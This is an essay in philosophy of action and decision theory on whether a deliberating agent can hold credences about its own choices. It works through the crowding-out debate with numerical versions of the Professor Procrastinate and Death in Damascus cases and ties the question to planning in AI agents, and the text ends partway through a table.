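# Must a planning agent predict its own future actions?

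## The question, and one example to test it on

A planning agent chooses what to do now partly for the sake of what it will do later. A student enrols in a course that benefits her only if she keeps attending. A software agent takes apart a working program to rebuild it, which leaves the program worse if the agent stops halfway. In both cases the first step is a good one only if the agent takes the later ones, so it seems to need some view of what it will do.

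Philosophers of action and decision theorists disagree about what sort of view an agent has of its own future actions. It might be a forecast, like one the agent could make about a colleague, or a decision, which settles the matter and leaves nothing to forecast. Some philosophers also hold that an agent cannot treat a choice as something to predict while making it. The dispute is older than planning machines, but it now bears on their design too.

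### Predicting and deciding

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates prediction from decision by comparing a player who expects to lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both believe they will lose. The first reaches this belief by looking at evidence, such as the opponent's strength, and the second by considering reasons to lose, such as the chance to save some energy. On Hieronymi's account, they are answering different questions. The first player's question is whether I will lose, which anyone can ask about anyone. The second player's question is whether to lose, which only the player can ask, and the answer is an intention, a commitment that settles what to do.

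A person can be certain that she will do something without having decided to do it. Hieronymi imagines a volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists steer her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she predicts that she will walk. But to walk intentionally, she still has to decide to, and she will decide because of something she sees in favour of walking, not because of the evidence that she will walk.

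A person's predictions about herself can still inform her decisions. A player may throw the match because she predicts that she would lose it anyway. Good decisions often depend on such predictions, for instance about whether one is likely to forget a password. It remains an open question whether a person can hold a prediction about a choice while making it.

### Options, later choices and credences

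That last question concerns options. An option is an action the agent can choose now and is deliberating about. A later choice is one the agent will face later. The same act can belong to a later choice at first and then become an option. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek uses the example of choosing red or white wine with dinner. In the morning this is a later choice. When the time comes to order, ordering red and ordering white are options.

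Hájek also separates predictions from credences. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. Someone can give each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million credence of winning without predicting which will win. An act credence is an agent's credence that it will take a particular one of its current options, such as a credence of 2/3 that it will order the red while it is still deciding.

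The crowding-out thesis is the claim that a deliberating agent does not, or should not, have any act credences. Its usual slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", though the thesis in this form excludes all act credences, not only confident forecasts. Rabinowicz says in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that most of its defenders apply it only to the choice at hand. They don't object to a diner thinking in the morning that she will probably order the red. This restriction matters for planning because almost every step in a plan after the first is a later choice.

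### The reviewer

A well-known case from moral philosophy is well suited to testing these views. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, introduced Professor Procrastinate in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the standard version. A graduate student wants comments on a paper before presenting it as a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student finds another reader, receives mediocre comments and gets a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but never writes the review, the student gets no offer. In the story, the professor could write the review but would not.

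Moral philosophers dispute what someone in this position ought to do. With two changes the case becomes a problem about forecasting. The first is to drop the stipulation that the review will not appear, and leave that uncertain. The second is to put numbers on the outcomes:

- Declining is worth 6.
- Accepting and writing the review is worth 10.
- Accepting and never writing it is worth 0.

Let q be the probability that the reviewer writes the review after accepting. The value of accepting is then the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

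value of accepting = 10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q

Declining is worth 6 whatever q is, so accepting is better only when q is above 0.6. A reviewer with a q of 0.9 can expect 9 from accepting and should accept. With a q of 0.5 she can expect only 5, so she should decline, even though the best possible outcome requires accepting.

The probability q is a conditional self-prediction. It is the reviewer's probability that she will write, on the supposition that she has accepted. Her act credence would instead be her credence that she will accept, because that is the choice she is deliberating about now. She won't choose whether to write until some weeks later, and she could be quite sure about q while having no idea yet whether she will take the job on. Once she has accepted and the free Saturday arrives, writing becomes an option, and the crowding-out thesis would then apply to it.

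There is a second ambiguity in q. The review might fail to appear because the reviewer never starts it, or because she starts and cannot finish, say because the paper is beyond her. An estimate of whether she will start is an action forecast, and an estimate of whether the work will get done is a success forecast. Suppose her credence is 0.7 that she will start, and 0.8 that she will finish if she does. The probability of a finished review is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so accepting is worth 5.6 and she should decline. If she could make sure she started, the probability would rise to 0.8 and accepting would be worth 8. Making up her mind might conceivably raise the 0.7, but it does little to raise the 0.8, which depends on her competence and luck. The example is clearest if she is certainly able to write the review whenever she chooses to, because q is then purely a forecast of what she will do.

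### Must she estimate q?

The reviewer could treat q like any other unknown quantity and estimate it from her record. She delivered five of the last ten reviews she agreed to write, so she would set q at about 0.5 and decline. But she might well object that whether she writes the review is up to her. On this view, if she accepts with a firm plan to write, she will write, so q is 1 and accepting is worth 10. The question is whether she must estimate q or may make it 1 by planning to write.

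The word "plan" is part of the difficulty. In much of engineering and AI, a plan is a sequence of actions: accept, read the paper, write the review. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may meet, such as "if it is Saturday and the review is unwritten, write". Having a plan or a policy does not guarantee that anyone will follow it.

Philosophers of action use "plan" in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Bratman's influential account, in which intentions are plans the agent has committed to. These plans are usually partial, so the reviewer can decide now to write the review and choose the time and wording later. They also resist reconsideration, so she doesn't decide again each morning whether to write it. Forming such an intention is different from inferring from evidence that one will act.

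Even on this stronger meaning, it is unclear whether planning raises q to 1. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful he is, does not believe he will. If that is a real intention, a person can plan to do something and still doubt that it will happen. Other philosophers think intending to do something involves believing one will do it, and some of them reply that the forgetful man intends only to try.

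### The rival answers

Two of the disputed positions differ on whether the reviewer can have a credence that she will accept. Isaac Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that she cannot coherently predict what she will do while deliberating about it. Hájek holds that she can have credences about her own options, and James Joyce agrees in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). Amanda Askell states the disagreement as a question in her note *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019): can I treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to my doing it?

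The remaining positions concern q, and decision theorists have named the main ones. A naive chooser accepts because accepting is the first step of the plan that looks best, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choice and picks the best present step given that prediction. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of a person who would most like to watch one episode of a television series in a coffee break, but foresees that she will then want a second, and so watches none. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even when she would choose differently if she were choosing afresh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) attributes versions of this idea to Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who argue that adopting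 a plan can affect what it is rational to do later, even when it doesn't change the payoffs.

The reviewer may also be able to change the situation she will face later. She might promise the student's supervisor a date, or bet a friend that she will deliver. This is precommitment, which means taking a step now that removes or penalises a later option. Suppose that arranging the bet lowers her payoff by 1 and raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. Accepting with the bet is then worth 9 − 1 = 8, which is better than declining.

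Hieronymi thinks several of these responses can be appropriate, depending on the circumstances. When all is well, a person who thinks she should write the review simply plans to write it and needs no extra incentives. If she has strong reason to expect she won't write it, she should look for a strategy that makes writing it likely. If she can't find one, she should decline. Hieronymi regards having to work around one's own future decision as a sign of disunity in the agent and an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

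### Why the question arises for AI systems

Many AI systems plan with a world model, a program that forecasts what will happen if the system acts in a certain way. *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act, describes several uses for such forecasts, the most familiar of which is to predict the results of several candidate actions and compare them. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the world model is a language model that takes the agent's current observation, its goal and a proposed action, and predicts what the agent will observe next. Because the action is an input, the model predicts what would happen if the agent took it and doesn't predict whether the agent will.

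This seems harmless for a single action, since the agent is about to choose it or not, but longer plans are different. As *World Models* (2026) explains, a planner of this type takes a candidate sequence of actions, simulates the states that would follow over some horizon, and searches for the sequence with the best result. Given the reviewer's problem, such a planner would score "accept, then write" at 10, "decline" at 6 and "accept, then do not write" at 0, so it would choose to accept. But it reaches the score of 10 by assuming that the second action will happen. If the system will choose again when it is time to write, or if another component will choose, there is a real probability that the second action never happens, and that probability is the machine's q.

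A small version of this gap can occur within one step. The agent in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) first drafts an action, and a world model forecasts the consequence. If the forecast is confident enough, the agent sees it before choosing its final action, which may differ from the draft. When it does, the system runs the world model again on the chosen action, because otherwise it would learn from a forecast about an action the agent didn't take.

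Some language-model agents come closer to describing their own future actions. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a model to write out the path it expects to follow, such as a search, the likely results and a follow-up step if the results are ambiguous, and to attach a confidence score, such as 90 per cent. The score doesn't show how much of that confidence is about the agent's own later steps and how much is about what the search will return.

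The question also arises for an agent that works through a long task without an explicit world model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines the relevant estimate as the probability that an agent built on a given model will complete a given task, given the information available when the estimate is requested. That information may be only the task description, or it may include half-finished work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) elicits such estimates before the model has attempted anything. The reviewer is in the same position when the invitation arrives.

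*Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on computer tasks, points out that an agent needs to estimate its chance of success to decide how much effort to spend and when to hand a task to a stronger model. Handing over a task is like declining one, in that it gives up the best outcome for a safer one. An agent that overrates its chances will keep tasks it should hand over, and every model tested in the comparison overrated its chances. However, even a well-calibrated estimate of success may not show what the agent will do, because an agent that abandons a repair halfway and one that finishes it incorrectly both count as failures.

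## The case that deliberation crowds out prediction

The crowding-out thesis applies to accepting and declining the invitation while the reviewer is deciding between them. The arguments for the thesis differ considerably in kind, and several depend on a particular view of what a credence is.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims. The weak thesis is that an agent does not assign "extreme probabilities, one or zero" to the options she is choosing among. The strong thesis, which is the crowding-out thesis proper, is that she does not assign them "any probabilities at all". Under the weak thesis, the reviewer can be 70 per cent confident that she will accept, but not certain. The strong thesis rules out even 70 per cent confidence. Many philosophers have held some form of the weak thesis, but the strong thesis has fewer defenders, chiefly Levi and, before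 him, Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*.

The weak thesis is plausible because a reviewer who is already sure she will decline an invitation seems to have nothing left to decide. Levi holds that accepting is then no longer an option for her, even if it is still in her power. Rabinowicz finds this controversial. The reviewer might be sure she will decline only because she is sure she won't think about the invitation, and still believe that she might accept if she thought about it.

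Levi also considers the weak thesis, as worded, trivially false. The reviewer can be certain that she will do one thing or the other, and this is already a prediction with probability 1. He adds that probability 1 is not the same as certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it won't. In his corrected version, the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that her taking it is consistent with everything she is certain of. His strong thesis excludes credences in single options and in groups of options, except for the certainty that she will take one of the options.

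The strong thesis allows conditional credences, so the reviewer can keep q, her probability of writing if she accepts. But it implies that she can't have an overall credence that the review will get written. Suppose that q is 0.5 and that she certainly won't write the review if she declines. If she had a credence of 0.25 that she will write it, she could divide 0.25 by 0.5 and get a credence of 0.5 that she will accept, which the thesis rules out. Spohn draws the same conclusion for every event that depends on the agent's act. Hájek counts it against the thesis. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the thesis implies that he can't have a credence that she will worry.

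### Act credences have no role in choosing

In Spohn's simplest argument, an agent compares her options by what she thinks each would lead to and how much she likes those results. The reviewer compares 10q with 6. If q is 0.9, accepting is worth 9, whether she thinks she is 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely to accept. Because her act credence makes no difference to her choices or preferences, an observer could not work it out from them. Decision theorists use credences to represent attitudes that show up in choices, so Spohn concludes that their models should contain no act credences.

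He used this principle against Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns probabilities to acts as it does to any other proposition. The probability of a result given an act is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, so it is undefined if the act is not assigned a probability. Rabinowicz thinks this is a minor problem, because a theorist can take the conditional probability as given and assign no probability to the act itself, as the calculation with q does.

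The obvious reply to Spohn is that an agent can still have a belief that is useless for her purpose. An hour before she opened the invitation, the reviewer may have had good evidence that she would accept the next one. Beginning to deliberate doesn't discredit that evidence, so Rabinowicz asks why she should give up a harmless credence. Hájek takes a parallel from Edward Elliott. In standard decision theory, an agent's preferences about events that her act can't affect have no bearing on which act is best, yet people obviously have such preferences. Both critics also deny that credences about one's own acts are useless. These credences can guide how much thought each option gets, for example, and in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) an agent's probabilities for her acts change as she deliberates.

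Rabinowicz reports that Spohn answered, in private correspondence, that such uses belong to a theory of the process of deliberating. In Spohn's view, decision theory is not such a theory, and no adequate one exists. Levi concedes more. He claims only that act credences are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that a deliberating agent is unable to have them or that having them is incoherent. A person could agree with Levi and still say that the reviewer is 70 per cent confident that she will accept.

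### Bets on one's own act

Both defenders argue for a stronger conclusion by appealing to betting. On a common view, a credence is a betting rate. Suppose someone would pay up to 45 for a bet that returns 100 if it rains, and would sell the same bet for 45 or more. Her betting rate is 45/100, so her credence in rain is 0.45. Spohn argues that nobody has a betting rate for an act she is deciding on, because her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds.

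Rabinowicz illustrates this with a choice in which option B is worth 4 more than option A. The reviewer faces such a choice if q is only 0.2, since accepting is then worth 2 and declining 6. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she accepts. The bet would add 5 to the value of accepting, making it 7, so she should take the bet and accept. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would raise the value of accepting only to 4, which is still less than declining, so she should refuse it. But the price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases, so she would treat the two bets alike if her willingness to bet reflected a credence.

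This argument has a gap. The reviewer should take the first bet only if she is sure that she will then accept, since otherwise she might lose her 10. Rabinowicz points out that she could be sure of this only by being sure that she will act rationally. If she can also work out which act is rational, she is certain what she will do, which the weak thesis forbids. So Spohn's argument for the strong thesis seems to require that the weak thesis is false.

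Rabinowicz repairs the argument by supposing only that the agent will probably accept if she takes the bet. A betting rate should measure the credence she had before anyone offered a bet, but an attractive offer now raises her credence that she will accept. The repaired argument seems to prove too much, however, because a bet on what she will order at dinner next month would also change her credence about that, and Levi wants to allow credences about later choices. A defender can reply that she might forget the dinner bet as soon as she made it, so it would give her no motive at dinner. With a present choice, she decides on the bet and the act together and has no time to forget.

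Rabinowicz accepts the argument that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek gives the example of being highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet interferes with the event, but we wouldn't infer from this that he had no credence about falling asleep before the bet.

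Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an act credence. The reviewer agrees to take whichever side of a bet the other party chooses, without knowing which it will be. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she accepts the invitation, and her credence that she will is 0.4. At a price of 5, buying the bet has an expected value of −1 and selling it +1. At a price of 4, both have an expected value of 0. If she judges the arrangement by its worst case, she will agree to it only at a price of 4, which shows that her credence is 0.4. Because she can't tell whether accepting the invitation would win or lose her money, the bet gives her no extra motive. He admits that this is fragile. If she suspects which side she will get, she has a motive again, and if she follows a different rule for choosing under uncertainty, such as Levi's own, she will refuse the arrangement altogether.

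Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's definition of credences in the 1920s. Ramsey took a person's degree of belief to be the extent to which she is prepared to act on it, and measured it by her choices among gambles. Liu and Price compare the gambles to a bank of switches that the agent can set as she likes, so that the settings reveal her credences. A gamble on the position of a switch only adds a reward for setting it that way, so Ramsey's model has no place for act credences, the agent's credences about her own acts. Liu and Price say that the model is trivial to extend to include them, and they don't treat their absence as a discovery about agents in general.

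### Levi's argument that rules of choice would exclude nothing

Levi uses bets differently. He treats the bet and the act as a single decision with four options. Suppose q is 0.9, so that accepting is worth 9 and declining 6, and someone offers the reviewer a bet that pays 10 if she accepts. If the price of the bet is C, the four options have these values:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
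| Accept the invitation | 19 − C | 9 |
| Decline the invitation | 6 − C | 6 |

At any price below 10, the best option is to take the bet and accept the invitation. Even at a price of 9.90, this option is worth 9.10, more than any other. So she would pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 10, and her betting rate on accepting is 1. If a credence is a betting rate, she is certain that she will accept.

The weak thesis then implies that declining is not an option for her. The same would happen in every choice with one best option, because the agent would be certain of taking it and the others would no longer be options. An agent is supposed to use rules of rational choice to decide which of her options to reject, but she would have none to reject. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoids it by denying that the agent has act credences.

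Rabinowicz objects that being willing to take a bet together with an act does not mean being willing to take the bet alone. He compares a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to change lanes and accelerate but would not accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Similarly, a reviewer with any doubt that she will accept the invitation would not pay 9.90 for a chance of 10. Levi replies that she cannot have this doubt in the example. Taking the bet and accepting the invitation is one of her options, so she must believe that she will carry it out if she chooses it. He agrees that she could have a credence about whether she will accept if she were considering the bet by itself, because she would then not be deliberating about the invitation.

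Levi seems right about the four options, but the reviewer's betting rate of 1 then shows only that she prefers accepting to declining. Levi himself says that a betting rate for a present option does not reveal a degree of belief, and that he always meant his argument to be conditional on equating the two. Anyone who doesn't equate them can agree with the table and still deny that the reviewer is certain of anything. Hájek adds that Levi seems to reject equating them elsewhere. In reply to a well-known argument that certain ways of revising beliefs expose a person to a series of bets with a sure loss, Levi said that the person would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets.

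Hájek has further objections that don't concern betting:

- A rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence rarely settles the matter.
- Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational. The table assumes that the reviewer has already worked out that accepting is worth 9. Until she has, declining remains a serious possibility.
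- A person can be certain that she will order the red wine and still be able to order the white. The rules of choice then still have work to do, because they can confirm that red is the better choice.

A defender might say that an ideally rational agent sees the best option immediately. Hájek answers that such an agent doesn't deliberate, so the thesis would not apply to her.

### The agent's authority over her own acts

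Ramsey also had a reason for excluding act credences that does not depend on bets. In a 1929 paper that Liu and Price quote, he considers someone who asks what will happen if she does something. Whether she will do it is not "an intellectual problem" for her, because she can make it true or false. She can therefore have a degree of belief about the result given the act without having one about the act itself.

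Huw Price has built two arguments on this idea. In 2007 he argued that an agent has, from her own point of view, no evidence about how she will choose. In 2012 he argued that her authority over her own acts "trumps" any merely predictive claim about them, including her own.

Hájek rejects both. The reviewer has evidence about her choice, since she knows how she answered earlier invitations and may notice a slight inclination to say yes that nobody else can detect. If her authority trumps what other people know, then they are the ones who should have no credence about her choice. She has more reason for a credence than they do because her evidence is better.

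This reply treats authority as superior evidence, but Ramsey seems to have meant something else. Suppose the reviewer has accepted eight of her last ten invitations. A colleague can reasonably put the chance of her accepting this one at 80 per cent. If she declines, her record doesn't show that she made a mistake, because her decision wasn't an estimate based on it. James Joyce, who otherwise opposes the crowding-out thesis, agrees that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

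But an agent's freedom to depart from the record doesn't prove that she has no credence about what she will do. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, whatever the earlier evidence suggested, yet people can still have credences about the result before the toss. Liu and Price conclude that something more than self-fulfilment must distinguish a choice from a toss.

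### Can a credence vanish and come back?

Hájek's most general objection is that the thesis makes credences disappear and return in ways that standard Bayesian principles don't allow. In the morning he may have a credence of 1/2 that he will order red wine that evening, which most defenders of the thesis accept. According to the thesis, he loses that credence when he starts deliberating at seven o'clock, and he has a credence again once he has chosen a few minutes later. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person changes her credences only in response to evidence, by a fixed rule. Starting to deliberate is not such evidence, and the rule cannot restore a credence once it is gone. A related principle requires a person's present credence to match the average of the credences she expects to have later. In the morning he expects to have no credence at seven, so there is nothing for his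 1/2 to match.

Rabinowicz suggests on the defenders' behalf that the mind has separate modules. The agent's credence about what she will do stays in the module that judges what is true, and the module that chooses has no access to it. The agent can switch between the two points of view. Rabinowicz doesn't adopt this proposal himself, because he sees no reason to shut out a harmless credence. He also quotes Howard Sobel's comment that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we would do, we could turn to that question and find that we already had an opinion, and that it would be strange to say we had only just formed it.

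Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, accept the gap and argue that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident until lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75 per cent confident, because she is between one view and the next. Real thinkers take time to update, so their credences will have gaps that the Bayesian rule doesn't describe. If deliberation is updating one's view of what one will do, it should produce gaps too.

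The comparison explains how a credence can be in suspense, but it doesn't fully answer Hájek. Miss Marple stopped relying on her 75 per cent credence because she learned something, but a diner who opens the menu need not have learned anything. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference. They also admit that one could describe Miss Marple as still having the old credence, marked as under review.

They then ask whether the gap is an accident of how an agent works, and compare two imaginary machines that decide at random whether to go left or right. The first tosses an internal coin and can go on considering evidence during the toss, so if it knows the coin is fair, it has a credence of 1/2 that it will go left. The second has no coin, so it has to unplug its own processor and toss that, and it can't consider any evidence until the processor is back in place. If people are like the second machine,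 because choosing takes up all their attention, the thesis is true of them. But it would then be a fact about human attention, and could be false of an agent built differently.

### Transparency

Liu and Price want a reason that doesn't depend on how an agent is built, and find one in the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence about yourself. But if she asks whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window, and so answer a question about your belief by answering one about the weather. Philosophers call this feature of one's own present thinking transparency. Moran thinks that action works in the same way. A person who asks herself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what would be best to do. She learns what she will do by deciding, rather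 than by studying herself.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast, and he can answer both. After a week of his wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question then seems only to repeat the first. He might find it hard to answer because he can't think about two things at once, or because his expectation keeps shifting as he decides. On Moran's view, the deeper reason is that someone who is deciding a matter can't also treat it as a fact about himself to be discovered.

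The guest's phone might still predict his order from his past breakfasts. Liu and Price reply that the phone is not part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it shares no responsibility for what he decides. They agree that the thesis is false of the guest and his phone together, if someone prefers to call that combination an agent.

This makes the thesis depend on what counts as part of an agent. Hájek notes that people attribute beliefs and decisions to groups, and he finds the thesis especially implausible for them. A hiring committee is a harder case than the phone because the member who estimates how the vote will go may also have a vote, and so share responsibility for the decision.

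Transparency also supports a weaker claim than the strong thesis. It excludes a credence that the agent reaches by studying herself while she deliberates, but not one that comes from her tentative decision or one that she formed earlier and still has. Hájek stresses that a person can have a credence without attending to it, which is the way she holds most of her beliefs. Liu and Price don't dispute this, but they think a credence that has lost its usual role is a credence only in a loose sense.

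### Choices that are hard to carry out

Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* (2016) replied to Hájek that he had attacked the wrong version of the thesis. Ordering wine is easy, and a person who decides on the red will get the red. The thesis is attractive because of harder cases, such as that of someone who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she goes against the evidence, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely make it.

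Vavova contrasts two runners who each have a 30 per cent chance of running a race. The first might not keep training, while the second will certainly train but needs to win her place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the runners should think about their chances differently, because the first can decide to keep training, whereas nobody can decide to win a lottery. If the first runner treats her training as a lottery, she is mistaken about what is up to her and may cause the failure she predicts.

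Vavova's own thesis is that deliberation complicates prediction, meaning that an agent like the first runner has credences about what she will do but should not use them as an observer would. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit will prepare badly, so an agent has to give such figures some weight. Vavova leaves open how the agent should use these credences. One suggestion is that the runner may accept that she has a certain objective chance of failing and still have a lower credence that she will fail. Vavova admits that this breaks the widely accepted rule that a person's credence should match the objective chance when she knows it.

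This is easier to believe than the strong thesis, but it gives up what Spohn and Levi were defending, which is that a deliberating agent has no credences about the actions it is choosing between. Most of the doubt in the marathon case is also about training runs months away. Those are later choices, and Levi never denied that people can have credences about them.

### Which arguments survive without betting rates

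Some of the dispute is about words, as Liu and Price argue of the disagreement between Levi and Joyce. Joyce regards a forming intention as partly a belief about what one will do. This belief grows stronger as an option looks better, and it tends to make itself true. Levi would call the same state an intention and keep the word "prediction" for conclusions from evidence. Both agree that earlier evidence need not constrain this state. Price has since suggested that a deliberating agent may have credences about her own acts after all, but muted ones that don't guide her decision. Hájek reports this suggestion and welcomes it as a retreat, because a muted credence is still a credence.

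Part of the dispute is substantive, though. Suppose a colleague asks the reviewer, while she is still undecided, how likely she is to be busy next Saturday. On the strong thesis she has no answer, because the answer depends on whether she accepts. If she can sensibly say "about 70 per cent", and the colleague can plan around it, then she has a credence about what she will do. Levi could say that she stopped deliberating for a moment in order to answer. But if she can stop so easily, and has a number ready when she does, there is little reason to think that deliberation removed her credence.

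The betting arguments fail once we distinguish credences from betting rates. They show that bets can't measure an act credence in the usual way, which Joyce describes as a difficulty of measurement, not an incoherence. Levi's argument about rules of choice fails for the same reason, because it depends on treating a betting rate of 1 as certainty. The weak thesis is unaffected, since it rests on the idea that an agent who is certain what it will do has nothing left to decide.

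Spohn's point that act credences play no part in ranking options also holds, though it gives no reason to think that agents lack such credences. The argument from transparency holds too, and it supports a limit on how an agent should reason. Joyce also accepts this limit and says it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should". Liu and Price consider an apparent exception, a person who does something because she predicted it and wants to prove herself right. Her reason is the past fact that she made the prediction, not her present confidence that it will come true. The reviewer can therefore be 70 per cent confident that she will accept, provided she still decides by comparing 10q with 6.

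## The case that an agent can predict the choice it is making

Spohn objected that even if an agent can have act credences, it may have no use for them. His critics answer that act credences help explain how a decision comes about, and that in some problems an agent can't properly value its options without them. Hieronymi defends the stronger claim that an agent can be certain what it will choose before it has chosen.

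### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce separates an agent's decision from the act it leads to. The reviewer sees accepting as under her control only if she is sure that deciding to accept would lead her to accept, and that deciding to decline would lead her to decline. Joyce calls this condition Efficacy. Given Efficacy, the reviewer's beliefs about her act depend on her beliefs about her decision, so Joyce has to explain what kind of beliefs an agent has about her own decision.

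His explanation, in passages that Liu and Price quote from his 2002 paper, builds on the philosopher David Velleman's work. Under the right conditions, beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Suppose the reviewer begins equally confident of deciding either way. She then works out that q is 0.9, so accepting is worth 9 and declining 6. As she takes this in, she grows more confident that she will decide to accept, and when she becomes certain of it, she has made her decision.

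Joyce considers the objection that such an agent believes whatever she likes. She can go from certain that she has decided to decline to certain that she has decided to accept without learning anything. With most beliefs this would be wishful thinking. If wanting the paper to be good made her confident that it was, she would have no more evidence of its quality than before. But her confidence that she will decide to accept makes that decision more likely, so each rise in confidence gives her more evidence that she will.

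These beliefs explain the act but don't justify it. The reviewer should accept because 9 is more than 6, and her confidence that she will accept does not raise the 9. Her confidence is instead part of what causes the act, since comparing the values makes her confident and her confidence leads her to act. Joyce therefore agrees with Spohn that act credences play no part in justifying a choice. He still thinks an adequate account of rational agency needs them, and says that deliberation "mandates" prediction.

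Liu and Price point out that Efficacy alone doesn't show that a deliberating agent needs act credences. "If I decide to accept, I will accept" is a conditional belief, which even the strong thesis allows. The need comes from Joyce's picture of deliberation as a growing belief, and Levi would call the same state a forming intention. Joyce has shown that act credences can be coherent and help explain action, but not that every deliberating agent has them.

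### Deciding what to think about

Rabinowicz suggests a use for act credences that doesn't depend on Joyce's picture. Deliberation takes time, and an agent can save some of it by giving less thought to options she is unlikely to take. Suppose the reviewer could also offer to write the review overnight. If this looks unattractive and she gives it a credence of 1 per cent, she needn't work out exactly what it is worth. Rabinowicz mainly has in mind options like this one, which look unattractive from the start. Giving an option less thought is risky when it is unlikely only because of habit, since a reviewer who always declines might never notice an invitation worth accepting.

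People also seem to compare the probabilities of their options while they are deciding. Hájek imagines a diner choosing her wine. She thinks she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine and then port with dessert, and much more likely to do either than to order a shot of petrol. He also imagines someone deciding between two university jobs. While she is still deliberating, one dean raises the salary by $10,000, and she naturally becomes more confident that she will take that job. The strong thesis implies that she has no such confidence to raise, even though her friends can become more confident on the same news.

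In some problems an agent can't avoid having an act credence. Rabinowicz mentions the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who needs to leave the motorway at the second exit. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. To work out where each option would lead, he has to estimate how likely he is to drive on at the other exit. Because he will reason the same way at both, his estimate for the other exit is also an estimate of what he will do at this one.

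### Death in Damascus

Brian Skyrms developed a model in which deliberating consists in revising one's credences about which act one will choose. Its standard test case is a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) retells the story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death follows an appointment book written weeks earlier on the basis of reliable predictions.

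Suppose that Death is in the city the man chooses with probability 0.9, whichever he chooses, and that survival is worth 10 and death 0. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about. The book is already written, so nothing the man does can change where Death will be. He should therefore value both cities using the same credence about Death's whereabouts:

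value of Aleppo = 10(0.9 − 0.8p)

value of Damascus = 10(0.1 + 0.8p)

If he is leaning towards Aleppo and p is 0.7, Aleppo is worth 3.4 and Damascus 6.6. He notices that Damascus is better and becomes less confident that he will go to Aleppo, so p falls. This also lowers his credence that Death is in Aleppo, which brings the two values closer together.

Skyrms requires only that the revisions "seek the good", which means that the agent raises his credence in an option only if it is better than the status quo. The status quo is the average value of the options, weighted by his act credences. Here it is 0.7 × 3.4 + 0.3 × 6.6 = 4.36, and Damascus beats it by 2.24. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online calculator for such problems, uses a rule with a constant k that sets how slowly the agent moves. When Damascus is the better city, the new p is k times the old p, divided by k plus the amount by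 which Damascus beats the status quo. With k set to 10, this gives 7 ÷ 12.24, or about 0.57. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.57 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.54 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.52 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

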